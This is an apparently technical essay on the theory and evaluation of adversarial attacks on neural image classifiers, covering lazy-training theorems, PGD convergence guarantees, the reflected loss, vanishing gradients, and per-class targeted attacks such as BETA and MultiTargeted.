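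The theorem severely restricts the network's width. At d = 784, the width must be at least 8.8 million units but, if C₄ = 1, at most 141, so no width qualifies. With the same C₄, some width qualifies only once d reaches about 3 million, the number of coordinates in a one-megapixel colour photograph. A larger C₄ would lower this threshold, but the theorem is essentially about very high dimensions.

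Experiments on smaller networks nevertheless follow the predicted pattern. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues trained networks of 1,000 to 100,000 units to tell zeros from ones in MNIST, stopping if any unit's weights moved further than C₀/√m. All the networks had a test error below 1%. As the number of pixels, d, rose from 25 to 784, the smallest gradient step that flipped a prediction shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√d. Allowing the weights to move further made the necessary step longer.

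### What keeps the theorems from contradicting each other

The convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues bounds the attack loss of the trained network by the best robust loss in a region around the start, plus a tolerance. Suppose that region is the neighbourhood in the lazy-training theorem. The corollary holds for any distribution, including the uniform distribution over a training set fixed before the weights are drawn, so every network in the region has adversarial examples for at least 90% of the training points. A misclassified point has a logistic loss of at least 0.693, so the best robust loss in the region is at least 0.9 × 0.693, or 0.62. The convergence theorem remains true, but its guarantee is of almost no use, because a network that outputs zero everywhere already has a loss of 0.69.

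Wang, Mianjy and colleagues make this point in their reply to Gao and colleagues. They add that the earlier theorem concerns training error while theirs concerns test error, but this difference does not resolve the conflict, because their corollary also applies to the training set. They also suggest that Gao and colleagues may be incorrect to assume that the kernel's family contains a robust function. This conflict is more serious, since Gao and colleagues use the assumption to prove that a robust network exists near initialization. In Gao and colleagues' construction, each unit moves by at most K/√m for some number K, which is the kind of movement that the lazy-training theorem allows.

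K can grow with the dimension d because it depends on the training data, the perturbation set and the target loss, whereas C₀ stays fixed. If the attacker can move an input by r and the gradient has length √(d/2), the network can resist only if its output is at least about r·√(d/2). Moving the weights adds at most C₀ to the output. For r = 0.05, the required output is about 1 when d is 784 and 61 when d is 3 million. With C₀ fixed, the attack therefore succeeds once d is large enough, but a robust network can exist if the weights may move further in higher dimensions.

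The initialization also matters. Gao and colleagues' two-layer network pairs units with equal starting weights and opposite output signs, so it initially outputs zero for every input. Its input gradient is therefore also zero, which leaves the one-step attack without the large random gradient it exploits. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues list the tied output weights among the "potentially unimportant" differences between the two settings, but a simple example suggests that the pairing is important.

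Shifting each w_s by a_s·u/√m, where u is a vector of length C₀, adds approximately u·x/2 to the output of a very wide network. If C₀ = 10 and x has a component of 0.5 along u, the shift adds 2.5. With paired units, that is the whole output. The gradient has length 5, so the attacker must move x by 0.5 to change the sign, in any dimension. If the starting weights are independent instead, the random initial function remains. At d = 784 the gradient then has length 20.4, and a move of about 0.12 is enough to change the sign. At d = 3 million, 0.002 is enough. So if a linear classifier separates the data with a wide margin, a robust network exists close to a paired start, and the lazy-training theorem does not extend to such networks.

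Dohmatob and Bietti (2022), in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, find the same effect in regression on quadratic functions with unlimited data. They analyse nearly linear networks with and without the initial function. If that function is kept and is badly scaled, the trained network can inherit its sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues proved that robust ReLU networks exist near a random start without pairing the units. The lazy-training theorem does not cover these networks because of the scale of their weights. Their assumption of well-separated data is not the reason, since the theorem holds for such data too. Multiplying all the hidden weights by a positive number does not change the sign of the output of a ReLU network without bias terms, so the relevant distance is how far the weights move relative to their starting size. Zhang and colleagues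 allow about m^(1/3) times as much relative movement as the theorem does, which is roughly 200 times as much for 8.8 million units. Their output weights are also so small that the initial function shrinks as the width grows. At that width and d = 784, the initial function's gradient would have a length of about 0.1, while the trained output can be about 1.

Two further conditions can keep the theorems from contradicting each other. If the attacker's radius is well below 1/√d, the one-step theorem does not apply, and a network near initialization may be robust. The theorems may also cover different widths. For example, Gao and colleagues' squared-ReLU construction has exponential width, far above the one-step theorem's upper limit of exp(d^0.24). But width alone is a weak way to reconcile the theorems, since that limit comes from the method of proof and Bubeck and colleagues leave the exponentially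 wide case open.

Under more generous conditions, Li and Telgarsky (2023) prove in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* that adversarial training near initialization can bring a two-layer ReLU network arbitrarily close to the best possible adversarial loss on new inputs. The result holds for general data and for perturbations that do not shrink as the network widens. Their bound grows with the distance the weights have moved, so it does not fix that distance in advance. The proof requires training to stop early and assumes an ideal attack that always returns the worst point in the perturbation set, which PGD may not do.

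A second experiment by Wang, Mianjy and colleagues shows the effect of distance. They trained networks against PGD on the same zeros and ones, but after every update they projected the weights back to within C₀/√m of their initial values. With 1,000 units and C₀ = 10, accuracy under PGD fell to zero once the attacker's radius slightly exceeded 5/√d, or 0.18 for full-size images. PGD training did not protect these networks, apparently because no network that close to initialization could resist the attack.

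They then fixed the radius at 0.2 and varied how far the weights could move. Below a C₀ of about 25, accuracy under PGD quickly dropped to zero. Slightly above 25, PGD found no adversarial examples at all. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues conclude that robustness may require leaving the lazy regime, though the distance is small. With 1,000 units, each weight vector starts with a length of about 28 and moves by 0.79, or less than 3%. The evidence for robustness above the threshold is weaker than the evidence for vulnerability below it, because the one-step theorem no longer guarantees that the gradient leads to an adversarial example if one exists.

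## A two-layer network on which PGD provably makes progress

The convergence theorem of Gao and colleagues bounds the loss under the attack used in training, so it does not establish how good PGD is as an attack. *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks* (Mianjy and Arora, 2023) analyses PGD itself on two-layer networks. It proves that PGD gets reasonably close to the best possible attack, provided that the best attack is strong enough. For many networks, no correctly classified input meets that condition. The proof is still useful because it shows what makes a network easy for PGD to attack, and the modified loss it uses reveals a common reason why PGD fails.

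### Convergence is not success

For a loss with many peaks, theorems about gradient ascent usually guarantee only that the search ends where no small move helps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, turned this into a score for attacks, the first-order stationary condition. If the search has reached x′ and g is the gradient of the loss there, the score is

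c(x′) = max of ⟨u − x′, g⟩ over all u in B(x).

This is the largest increase in loss that the gradient predicts for any move within the ball. For the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε it equals

c(x′) = ε·‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩.

The score is never negative, and a lower score means better convergence. It is zero if every coordinate has moved as far as it is allowed to in the direction of its gradient. It is also zero if g = 0, which Wang, Ma and colleagues list as a case of optimal convergence.

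On the flat-then-steep function from the first section, PGD therefore has a perfect score of zero before it takes a step. In the version with 0.01·x added, PGD stops at x = −1, where the gradient points out of the interval. The score is again zero, although the adversarial examples are at the other end of the interval.

If the loss is concave over the ball, the loss at x′ is at most c(x′) below the maximum, so a low score does mean success. Wang, Ma and colleagues assume strong concavity in their convergence theorem for adversarial training, as Seidman and colleagues did in their optimal-control analysis.

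In their experiments, the score tracked the strength of the attack. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 against PGD, attacked the test images, and sorted the results into 20 groups with scores from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy fell and loss rose roughly linearly as the score decreased. But this network had useful gradients. In a two-class network with a margin of 10 at x, where the absolute entries of the margin's gradient add up to 100, the cross-entropy gradient is the margin's gradient scaled by 0.000045. At ε = 8/255, the score at x is then 0.00014, which would put the unperturbed image in the best-converged of the 20 groups.

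*Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) recorded 20-step PGD runs against two adversarially trained networks and found that their mean final losses differed by only 0.052. It concludes that neither the level of the loss along the attack's path nor the smoothness of its rise reliably distinguishes a more robust network from a less robust one.

A weaker convergence guarantee for PGD preceded Mianjy and Arora's, which they describe as the first of its kind. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) studied two-layer networks with random weights, smooth hidden units and a squared-error loss. If the network is wide enough and the ball small enough, PGD with step size η gets within a distance of order √η of a local maximum in about 1/η² steps. The proof shows that the gradient doesn't vanish inside the ball and that the ball's surface has no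 saddle points where PGD could stall. The theorem doesn't compare the local maximum with the global one or address whether the label changes.

### The reflected loss

Mianjy and Arora compare PGD with the best attack in the ball, and they allow any weights in the hidden layer. Their network is

f(x) = Σ a_r·σ(w_r·x), with σ(u) = max(αu, u).

The network has m hidden units, which are leaky ReLUs with slope 1 for positive inputs and a smaller slope α for negative ones. With α = 0 they would be ordinary ReLUs, and with α = 1 the network would be linear. Each output weight a_r is fixed at +κ or −κ, and training changes only the matrix W, whose rows are the w_r. ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of W's squared entries. The labels y are +1 and −1, the margin is z = y·f(x), and the attacker may move x by a straight-line distance of up to ν.

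The usual loss on the margin is log(1 + e^(−z)). For the attack only, Mianjy and Arora replace it with

−log(1 + e^z),

which is the same curve reflected through the origin. Training still updates the weights with the usual loss.

They motivate the change by noting that the usual loss is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, whereas an attacker ought to maximise a lower bound. With two classes this makes no difference to which point is best. Both losses rise whenever the margin falls, so they have the same maximum and rank all points in the same order. (With three or more classes they can disagree, as a grid search in the paper confirms.)

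But the slopes are very different. The gradient of the usual loss is the margin's gradient multiplied by −1/(1 + e^z), and for the reflected loss the multiplier is −1/(1 + e^(−z)). At a margin of 10, the multipliers have sizes 0.000045 and 0.99995. The usual loss is nearly flat where the network is confidently right, which is where most attacks begin, while the reflected loss becomes nearly flat when the network is confidently wrong, after the attack has succeeded.

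The reflected loss is also a concave function of the margin, and the proof depends on this.

### The theorem and its proof

Rescaling W doesn't change any label, so Mianjy and Arora divide the margin by ‖W‖. They call a point x* in the ball a β-effective attack if its normalised margin is at most −β, which means the network must misclassify x* with some confidence.

Theorem 3.2 assumes that a β-effective attack x* exists with

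β ≥ 2ν(1 − α)κ√m.

PGD starts at x, takes T steps of size η ≤ 1/(κ²m‖W‖²) up the gradient of the reflected loss, and returns the best point it visited. Let p be the probability that the network gives to the wrong class, 1/(1 + e^z). Then

p(x*) ≤ 2·p(x_PGD) + 4ν²/(ηT).

The proof tracks the distance between the attack and x*, much as the convergence theorem for training tracked the distance between the weights and θ*. Let x_t be the attack's position at step t and z_t its margin. The attack tries to make R(z_t) = log(1 + e^(z_t)) small. A leaky ReLU network is linear as long as no unit's input changes sign, so let z̃_t be the margin that x* would have if every unit kept the slope it has at x_t. Then

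‖x_{t+1} − x*‖² ≤ ‖x_t − x*‖² − η·R(z_t) + 2η·R(z̃_t).

Three facts give this inequality. Because x* lies inside the ball, projecting onto the ball cannot move the attack further from x*. Concavity turns the slope of the reflected loss into a difference between two loss values. The limit on η keeps the squared length of each step small enough to absorb.

The last step is to compare z̃_t with z*, the true margin of the best attack. A unit has different slopes at x_t and x* only if its input w_r·x changes sign between them, and then w_r·x* is at most ‖w_r‖ times the distance between the two points. If that distance is at most ν, the total error over all units is at most (1 − α)κ√m·‖W‖·ν. The condition on β keeps this error to at most half the size of z*, so z̃_t ≤ z*/2.

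Two points in a ball of radius ν can be 2ν apart, but the attack starts at the centre, so its distance from x* is at most ν at first. From then on, each step either brings it no further from x* or begins at a point where R(z_t) is already below 2R(z*/2), which is as good as the theorem promises. (With a random start, the distance could be 2ν and the same argument would need twice the β.) Averaging over all the steps gives

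log(1 + e^(z_PGD)) ≤ 2·log(1 + e^(z*/2)) + ν²/(ηT),

and some algebra turns this into the theorem's statement about probabilities.

### What the bound guarantees

The theorem as published never guarantees, alone, that PGD finds an adversarial example. As T grows, it guarantees only that p(x_PGD) is at least half of p(x*). Since p(x*) is less than 1, this lower bound is always below 0.5, the value p must exceed for the network to make an error.

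The inequality just before it in the proof is stronger. PGD has changed the label when z_PGD is negative, that is, when log(1 + e^(z_PGD)) is below log 2. In the limit of many steps this is certain if

2·log(1 + e^(z*/2)) < log 2,

which means e^(z*/2) < √2 − 1, or z* < −1.76. The best attack must therefore make the network wrong by a margin of more than 1.76, without normalisation, before the proof guarantees that PGD makes it wrong at all. At that margin the network gives the wrong class a probability of 85%.

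An attacker can easily get around this threshold by multiplying the network's output by a constant, which doesn't change any label. Take α = 0.9, κ = 1/√m and ν = 0.1, and suppose that the best attack has a normalised margin of −0.05. If ‖W‖ = 10, then z* is −0.5 and the guarantee doesn't apply for any number of steps. Increasing ‖W‖ to 100 changes z* to −5, and 187 steps of the largest allowed size are then enough. However, the allowed step size shrinks with the square of the constant.

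The condition on β is a more serious restriction. With κ = 1/√m, α = 0.5 and ν = 0.1, it is

β ≥ 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.1.

The proof shows that the gradient of the normalised output has length at most κ√m, which is 1 here, so moving the input by 0.1 lowers the normalised margin by at most 0.1. If the network classifies x correctly, the margin starts above zero and stays above −0.1, so no attack on x is 0.1-effective.

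In general, an attack can lower the normalised margin by at most νκ√m, while the theorem requires the margin to reach −2ν(1 − α)κ√m. When α is 0.5 or less, the second number is at least as large in magnitude as the first, so the network already misclassifies every input that the theorem covers. This applies to all the usual choices of α, such as 0.01, and to ordinary ReLU units.

When α is above 0.5, the theorem covers some correctly classified inputs, but the network is closer to linear. For example, a leaky ReLU with α = 0.9 computes 0.95u + 0.05|u|. With κ = 1/√m and ν = 0.1, the required β then falls to 0.02, and the theorem can apply to inputs with normalised margins of up to 0.08. At α = 1 the required β is zero, but the network is then linear, and there is already a formula for the best attack on it.

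Corollary 3.6 appears to remove the restriction. It states that the guarantee for training can hold for any β above zero, however small, if one sets

κ = β/(2ν(1 − α)√m).

But κ multiplies the whole output, so dividing κ by ten also divides every normalised margin by ten. A 0.01-effective attack on the new network is therefore a 0.1-effective attack on the old one. For example, reaching β = 0.001 with α = 0.5 and ν = 0.1 requires κ√m = 0.01, and then no attack can lower the normalised margin by more than 0.001. The corollary only rescales β, and the theorem covers no additional adversarial examples.

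### A network with three hidden units that defeats the attack

Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that their analysis does not extend to β = 0 unless the network is linear. The main reason they give is that PGD only approaches the best attack in a finite number of steps, so a marginal attack, which barely changes the label, could take arbitrarily long to find. A small example shows that PGD can also fail no matter how long it runs, even when the best attack is not marginal.

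Let the input have two coordinates, let x = (1, 0) with label +1, and let ν = 0.1. Take

f = 2x₁ + 5x₂ when x₂ < 0.02x₁, and f = 3x₁ − 45x₂ otherwise.

The two formulas agree along the line x₂ = 0.02x₁. A leaky ReLU network with three hidden units can compute this function for any α below 1, using two units for a linear part and one for the bend.

At x the margin is 2, and it falls fastest in the direction (−2, −5). PGD therefore lowers x₂, away from the bend, and ends on the edge of the ball at about (0.963, −0.093), where the margin is 1.46 and the network is still correct. On the other side of the bend, at about (0.993, 0.100), the margin is −1.51. The reflected loss doesn't help, because it only changes the length of the gradient. More steps don't help either, because PGD moves downwards from every point with x₂ below 0.02x₁. The stationary condition, adapted to this ball, is zero at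 the point where PGD stops.

This does not conflict with the theorem. At α = 0.5 and κ = 1/√3, the network's ‖W‖ must be about 195, so the best attack's normalised margin is −0.008, far from the required −0.1.

In two dimensions, random restarts solve the problem. About 37% of the ball lies beyond the bend, so PGD with ten random starts would find the error 99% of the time.

### The guarantee for training

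Mianjy and Arora combine the attack theorem with an analysis of training on linearly separable data. They assume that every input x has length at most R and that some unit vector v satisfies y(v·x) ≥ γ for every example (x, y), with γ larger than the attacker's radius ν. The linear classifier v is then robust, since every perturbed input stays on the correct side of the boundary by at least γ − ν. They acknowledge that such data doesn't require a nonlinear network, but they want to know whether adversarial training of one works even in this simple setting.

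The proof tracks the alignment between W and a reference network built from v. Each training step increases the alignment by an amount proportional to p, the probability of the wrong class at the attacked point. This holds wherever the attacked point is in the ball, because v classifies every point there correctly. The alignment cannot exceed ‖W‖, which grows only like the square root of the number of steps, so p cannot stay large.

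Like Gao and colleagues' theorem, this part of the argument holds for any attack that stays inside the ball, but it covers networks of any width and also bounds errors on new inputs. Mianjy and Arora then use the attack theorem to extend the bound from PGD's output to the worst point in the ball.

Theorem 3.4 states the result. For a tolerance τ, and averaging over the random training examples, some network reached during training has β-effective attacks on at most a fraction 2τ of new inputs, for the same β as before. The number of training steps is of order

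(R + ν)²/((γ − ν)²α²τ²),

with one fresh example per step, and each attack must take at least 8ν²/(ητ) steps. With R = 1, γ = 0.3, ν = 0.1, α = 0.9, τ = 0.05 and small starting weights, the full formula gives about 960,000 training steps. The α² in the denominator excludes ordinary ReLU units.

For α up to 0.5, only inputs that the network already misclassifies can have β-effective attacks, so a bound on the share of inputs with such attacks is no stronger than a bound on the ordinary test error and implies no robustness. Near α = 1, the theorem does bound real vulnerability, but only for almost linear networks and data that a linear classifier could handle.

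### Vanishing gradients on handwritten digits

The reflected loss has a more practical use in the experiments. Mianjy and Arora trained networks with 100 ReLU units to tell zeros from ones in MNIST and attacked them with both losses. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.1 or, in the ℓ2 case, move the whole image by a distance of up to 2. The network with ordinary training had the following error rates on the 2,115 test images, averaged over ten runs.

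| Attack | Usual loss | Reflected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 23.6% | 23.6% |
| Basic iterative method | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| ℓ∞ PGD | 3.3% | 28.6% |
| ℓ2 PGD | 0.3% | 25.6% |

An engineer running ℓ2 PGD with the usual loss would count about 6 errors among the test images and might conclude that the network is highly robust. The reflected loss raises the count to about 541, so the attack with the usual loss missed adversarial examples that existed.

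The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction, so only their lengths can explain the difference. The fast gradient sign method and its iterated version, the basic iterative method, use only the sign of each gradient coordinate, and their results do not change. The paper's ℓ2 attack adds the gradient multiplied by a step size, without dividing by the gradient's length. The ℓ∞ PGD in the table apparently does the same and then clips the result. The sign-based update that most papers call ℓ∞ PGD corresponds to the basic iterative method here.

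The step size started at 10 and fell to a fifth of its value every ten steps, so the step sizes sum to at most 125. Suppose an image has a margin of 10 that falls by 6 for each unit of distance. An error is then 1.67 away, within the allowed 2. The usual loss multiplies the margin's gradient by 0.000045, so the whole attack moves the image by only about 0.04. With the reflected loss, the first step has length 60 before projection onto the ball cuts it to 2.

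With a constant step size of 10, PGD on the usual loss would reach the error in about 60 steps. If the margin were 20 and the gradient the same, it would take more than a million. The number of steps grows exponentially with the network's confidence, so the attack can appear to have converged when it has made little progress.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) identifies the same mistake in the evaluation of a published defence. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and more than 32% with a margin-based loss, where a gap of a few percentage points would be normal. The code omitted the sign step. Tramèr and colleagues note that the cross-entropy gradient is often 10⁻⁵ or smaller in size on confident predictions and can be as large as 1 on uncertain ones, while the margin's gradient tends to vary by no more than a factor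 of ten.

The adversarially trained MNIST networks have a smaller gap of the same kind. The network trained against ℓ2 PGD on the usual loss had an error rate of 0.2% under that attack and 3.4% under its reflected form. The reflected attack had caused a 25.6% error rate on the ordinary network, so the training still helped substantially. One likely reason is that margins are small early in training, when even the weak attack has usable gradients. Training against the reflected attack lowered the error rate under that attack further, to 0.8%.

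### When the gradient is exactly zero

Taking the sign of the gradient fails when the gradient is rounded to zero. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that this happens with the cross-entropy loss when the probability of the correct class is close enough to 1. They attacked a published CIFAR-10 network with 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD and found zeros in almost every coordinate of the gradient, which left the attack ineffective. Dividing the network's scores by a constant before computing the loss, which leaves every prediction unchanged, was enough to make the attack work much better.

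With two classes, the probability of the wrong class falls below the smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic, about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, at a margin of about 103. At larger margins, a sign-based attack that starts at x stays at x.

Ordinary training, with no attempt at defense, can produce such margins. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained classifiers to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. They ran 20 steps of PGD on 500 marked and 500 blank bubbles. On a ResNet-20, the gradient was exactly zero at the first step for all 1,000 images. On a smaller convolutional network, this happened for all 500 marked bubbles and none of the blank ones. That network gave the wrong class an average probability of about 10⁻²¹ on the blank bubbles, which is still well within what the computer can represent. The task was so easy that training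 made the networks extremely confident.

Mahmood and colleagues restored the attack by using a loss based on the difference between the two scores. The reflected loss should work too, since at large margins it almost equals the negative of the margin. Another remedy is to rescale the scores at every step. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, describe a method that divides the scores by the current gap between the top two. In a two-class problem, the rescaled margin is then always 1 and the wrong class has a probability of 27%. They derive a scaling factor that minimises the worst-case rounding error, and report stronger attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than with cross-entropy or the plain margin.

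Taking the gradient's sign or dividing by its length does not help when one gradient combines many predictions. A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, and the attack usually maximises the sum or average of the pixels' losses. Confident pixels contribute almost nothing to the combined gradient, and rescaling it does not change their share. *TsallisPGD* (2026) reports that PGD with cross-entropy therefore has difficulty changing the predictions for confident pixels and acts mainly on uncertain ones. It proposes a loss that lets the attacker choose the confidence level at which the gradient is strongest.

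### More than two classes

With several wrong classes, there is more than one way to reflect the loss. Mianjy and Arora choose the most direct extension, which maximises the log-probability of whichever wrong class is currently most likely. They give an example in which this fails. A linear classifier has the three scores 2x₁, x₁ and 10x₂, and the input (1, 0) belongs to the first class. The second class is the most likely wrong one, but its score cannot exceed the first class's within a radius of 0.3. The third class's score can, since at (1, 0.3) the scores are 2, 1 and 3.

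The extended loss pushes the input away from the third class, because lowering the third score raises the probability of the second class. Ordinary cross-entropy does better here. Its gradient at (1, 0) is about (−0.42, 0.90), which points mainly towards the third class. The MultiTargeted attack in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by attacking each wrong class in turn.

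Mianjy and Arora also used the extended loss to train a deep residual network on CIFAR-10. They trained with four radii from 2/255 to 16/255 and attacks of 2, 4, 16 and 32 steps, then tested every network with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts at a radius of 8/255. In all 16 comparisons, the reflected and usual losses gave robust accuracies within 0.61 percentage points of each other. At a training radius of 8/255 and 16 steps, for example, the figures were 48.8% and 48.9%. The number of training steps per attack mattered far more, since both figures were about 20% with only two steps.

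This fits the explanation based on gradient size. The reflected loss helps when a network is very confident and the attack uses the gradient's raw length. A CIFAR-10 network that PGD fools on half the test images is not confident throughout most perturbation sets, and standard ℓ∞ PGD discards the length anyway. However, every test used ordinary PGD as the attack, so the comparison would miss any adversarial examples that ordinary PGD fails to find.

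## When maximising cross-entropy misses an adversarial example

An attack can miss an adversarial example even when it finds the exact maximum of its loss, because the network may classify the highest-loss point correctly. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the fact that cross-entropy (divided by log 2) is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, which Mianjy and Arora also note. Minimising this bound is useful in training because it limits the 0-1 loss, but maximising it can fail as an attack because raising an upper bound doesn't have to raise the quantity it bounds.

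### An exact maximum that is not an error

Robey and colleagues compare two outputs that an attacker might be able to produce. Each lists the probabilities that a network gives to K classes, the first of which is correct:

A = (1/K + t, 1/K − t, 1/K, …, 1/K)

B = (0.5 − t, 0.5 + t, 0, …, 0)

Here t is a small positive number. With ten classes and t = 0.001, output A gives the correct class a probability of 0.101, slightly more than any other class gets, so the network classifies the input correctly with a cross-entropy of 2.29. Output B gives the correct class 0.499 and a wrong one 0.501, so the network misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is only 0.70. As t shrinks, the cross-entropy approaches log 10 (2.30) for A and log 2 (0.69) for B. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy will therefore always choose A and miss the adversarial example, B.

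An attacker can face this choice even with a linear classifier. In an appendix, Robey and colleagues give an example with two input coordinates and three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class and has scores of 1, 0 and 0. The attacker may move it by a straight-line distance of up to 0.8.

Cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where it equals 0.970. The scores there are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier is still correct. At about (0.57, −0.43) the scores are 0.43, −0.57 and 0.57, so the classifier wrongly picks the third class, but the cross-entropy is only 0.920. Lowering the correct class's score makes both wrong classes more competitive, while changing the first coordinate raises one wrong score and lowers the other. Cross-entropy can therefore be higher when several wrong classes score close to the correct one than when a single wrong class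 overtakes it.

The loss in this example has only one local maximum in the ball, so gradient ascent with small steps reaches (0, −0.2) from any starting point, and restarts don't help. Adversarial examples make up about 4.7% of the ball. An attack that checks the label at every point it visits might find one, but maximising the loss doesn't steer it towards one.

Mianjy and Arora demonstrated the mismatch by brute force. Their classifier returns its three input coordinates as scores, and the input is [3, 2, 1], which belongs to the first class. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.51 and move the input by at most 0.7078 in total. The change [−0.501, 0.5, 0] gives the scores 2.499, 2.5 and 1, so the second class narrowly wins and the attack succeeds. Mianjy and Arora laid a grid of 800 × 800 × 800 points over the region, ranked the points by loss, and counted how many of the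 top 10, 100 and 1,000 changed the label. Ranking by the reflected loss from the previous section put far more successful attacks at the top than ranking by cross-entropy did.

The highest cross-entropy in that region is about 0.807, at a point with scores of roughly 2.49, 2.48 and 1.12. The attack uses part of the allowed perturbation to raise the third score, which increases the loss even though that score can't become the highest. No point that changes the label has a cross-entropy above about 0.803. The example is delicate because the nearest error is 0.7071 away and the attacker's limit is only 0.1% larger. Only a few hundred of the grid's 512 million points are adversarial examples.

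### The range of losses that leaves the label open

The mismatch disappears with two classes. With K classes, it can occur only when the cross-entropy is between log 2 and log K. Below log 2, the classification is always correct. Above log K, it is always wrong, because the correct class has a probability below 1/K and some other class must have a higher one.

An attack that finds the exact maximum of the cross-entropy therefore finds an adversarial example if that maximum is above log K, and proves that none exists if it is below log 2. The attack can miss an adversarial example only when the maximum lies between these values, because the point it returns may be classified correctly while another point in the ball is misclassified.

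Robey and colleagues write that the maximum loss can be arbitrarily large while the attack causes no error. For cross-entropy, this is true only if the number of classes can grow without limit. The loss at a correctly classified point is at most 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. With ten classes, a point whose loss is between 0.69 and 2.30 may be classified correctly or incorrectly. Many of the maxima for adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks probably fall in this range, because these networks are rarely confident near the edge of the ball.

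### A separate search for each wrong class

An attack can avoid this failure by maximising the gap s_j − s_y, the score of a wrong class j minus the score of the correct class y. By Robey and colleagues' Proposition 1, if the largest gap over all wrong classes and all points of B(x) is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. If it is negative, the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the ball, so no adversarial example exists.

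Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs one gradient search per wrong class. Each search takes steps that increase the gap for its class, and projects the point back into the ball after every step. BETA then returns the point with the largest gap. On the linear classifier above, the search for the third class goes directly to the adversarial example at (0.57, −0.43).

This is close to the MultiTargeted attack that Gowal and colleagues proposed in 2019. They explain why running a separate search for each wrong class can beat a single search that minimises the margin. The single search follows whichever wrong class currently scores highest, and that class may not overtake the correct class anywhere in the ball. In their one-dimensional example with three classes, one wrong class gains on the correct class as the input moves right but never overtakes it, while the other gains as the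 input moves left and does overtake it. Half of all random starts lead to the right-hand end, so two restarts of the single search succeed 75% of the time, while two targeted searches always succeed.

Gowal and colleagues repeated the comparison on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. When an adversarial example existed, ordinary PGD with two restarts found one 96.16% of the time. When only one of the two wrong classes could become the top prediction, the rate was 92.39%. They point out that good classifiers have few such classes, so ordinary PGD is less reliable on them.

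The MultiTargeted paper proves that its method finds the best attack with one search per wrong class if the classifier is linear throughout a convex perturbation set. Robey and colleagues note that this theorem covers only linear functions, while their own proposition covers any network. But their proposition assumes that the search has already reached the maximum, which the theorem proves for gradient search in the linear case. In a deep network, the gap between a wrong class's score and the correct class's score can have many peaks, and neither result guarantees that gradient ascent finds the highest.

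The new objective helps little with that problem, as the small networks from earlier sections show. Both have two classes, so BETA runs a single search on the margin. When the search starts at the original input, it stalls on one network and moves in the wrong direction on the other, just as PGD did.

Gowal and colleagues' tests on image classifiers fit this division between objective and search. They gave MultiTargeted and a carefully tuned PGD attack the same number of gradient computations. On Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, PGD left an accuracy of 44.51% and MultiTargeted 44.05%. On a second CIFAR-10 network the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On an MNIST network PGD did slightly better, with 88.21% against 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that the MNIST network was far from linear around its inputs, so the number of starting points mattered more than the choice of loss. The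 differences on CIFAR-10, about half a percentage point, suggest that a well-tuned PGD attack loses little by searching without targets. (They also reflect local maxima of the margin, so the mismatch between cross-entropy and error may account for only part of them.)

A modest improvement in the attack can still change a comparison between networks. On ImageNet, a network with extra layers for removing noise appeared more robust than a standard one under ordinary PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

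### BETA and AutoAttack on nine networks

Robey and colleagues compared BETA with AutoAttack on nine of the most robust CIFAR-10 networks then available, at ε = 8/255. BETA ran for 30 steps with no restarts. The networks' accuracy was 0.03 to 0.17 percentage points higher under BETA than under AutoAttack, which corresponds to 3 to 17 more adversarial examples for AutoAttack on the full test set of 10,000 images. BETA was about five times faster on average.

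These results support searching once per class more than they support BETA in particular. A targeted version of Auto-PGD (PGD with an automatically adjusted step size), also run for 30 steps, matched or slightly beat BETA on all nine networks. This attack is already one of the four in AutoAttack, so the close agreement is unsurprising. That agreement also doesn't rule out adversarial examples that all these attacks miss.

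### Robust overfitting

During long training against PGD, a network's accuracy on new images under attack often peaks soon after the first cut in the learning rate and then declines, a pattern called robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between cross-entropy and classification error, and tested this by training networks against BETA.

BETA first runs an attacker that maximises the gap, then updates the network's weights to lower the cross-entropy at the point the attacker returns. This is the "non-zero-sum game" of the title, since the two sides no longer optimise the same quantity.

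The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy for ResNet-18 networks trained with four methods, each using ten attack steps during training. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. The first figure in each cell is for the saved version of the network that did best on separate validation images, and the second is for the last version.

| Training | Under 40-step PGD | Under 10-step BETA | Under Auto-PGD |
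|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.91% → 39.45% | 43.64% → 40.21% | 44.36% → 42.62% |
| TRADES | 47.76% → 42.92% | 44.31% → 40.97% | 43.34% → 41.33% |
| MART | 48.41% → 41.55% | 44.81% → 41.22% | 45.00% → 42.90% |
| BETA | 45.22% → 45.00% | 44.54% → 44.36% | 44.32% → 44.12% |

Training against BETA almost eliminated the decline, but it didn't produce a clearly more robust network. The best versions of all four networks are within about two points of each other under BETA and Auto-PGD, so saving the best version during training gives most of the same benefit.

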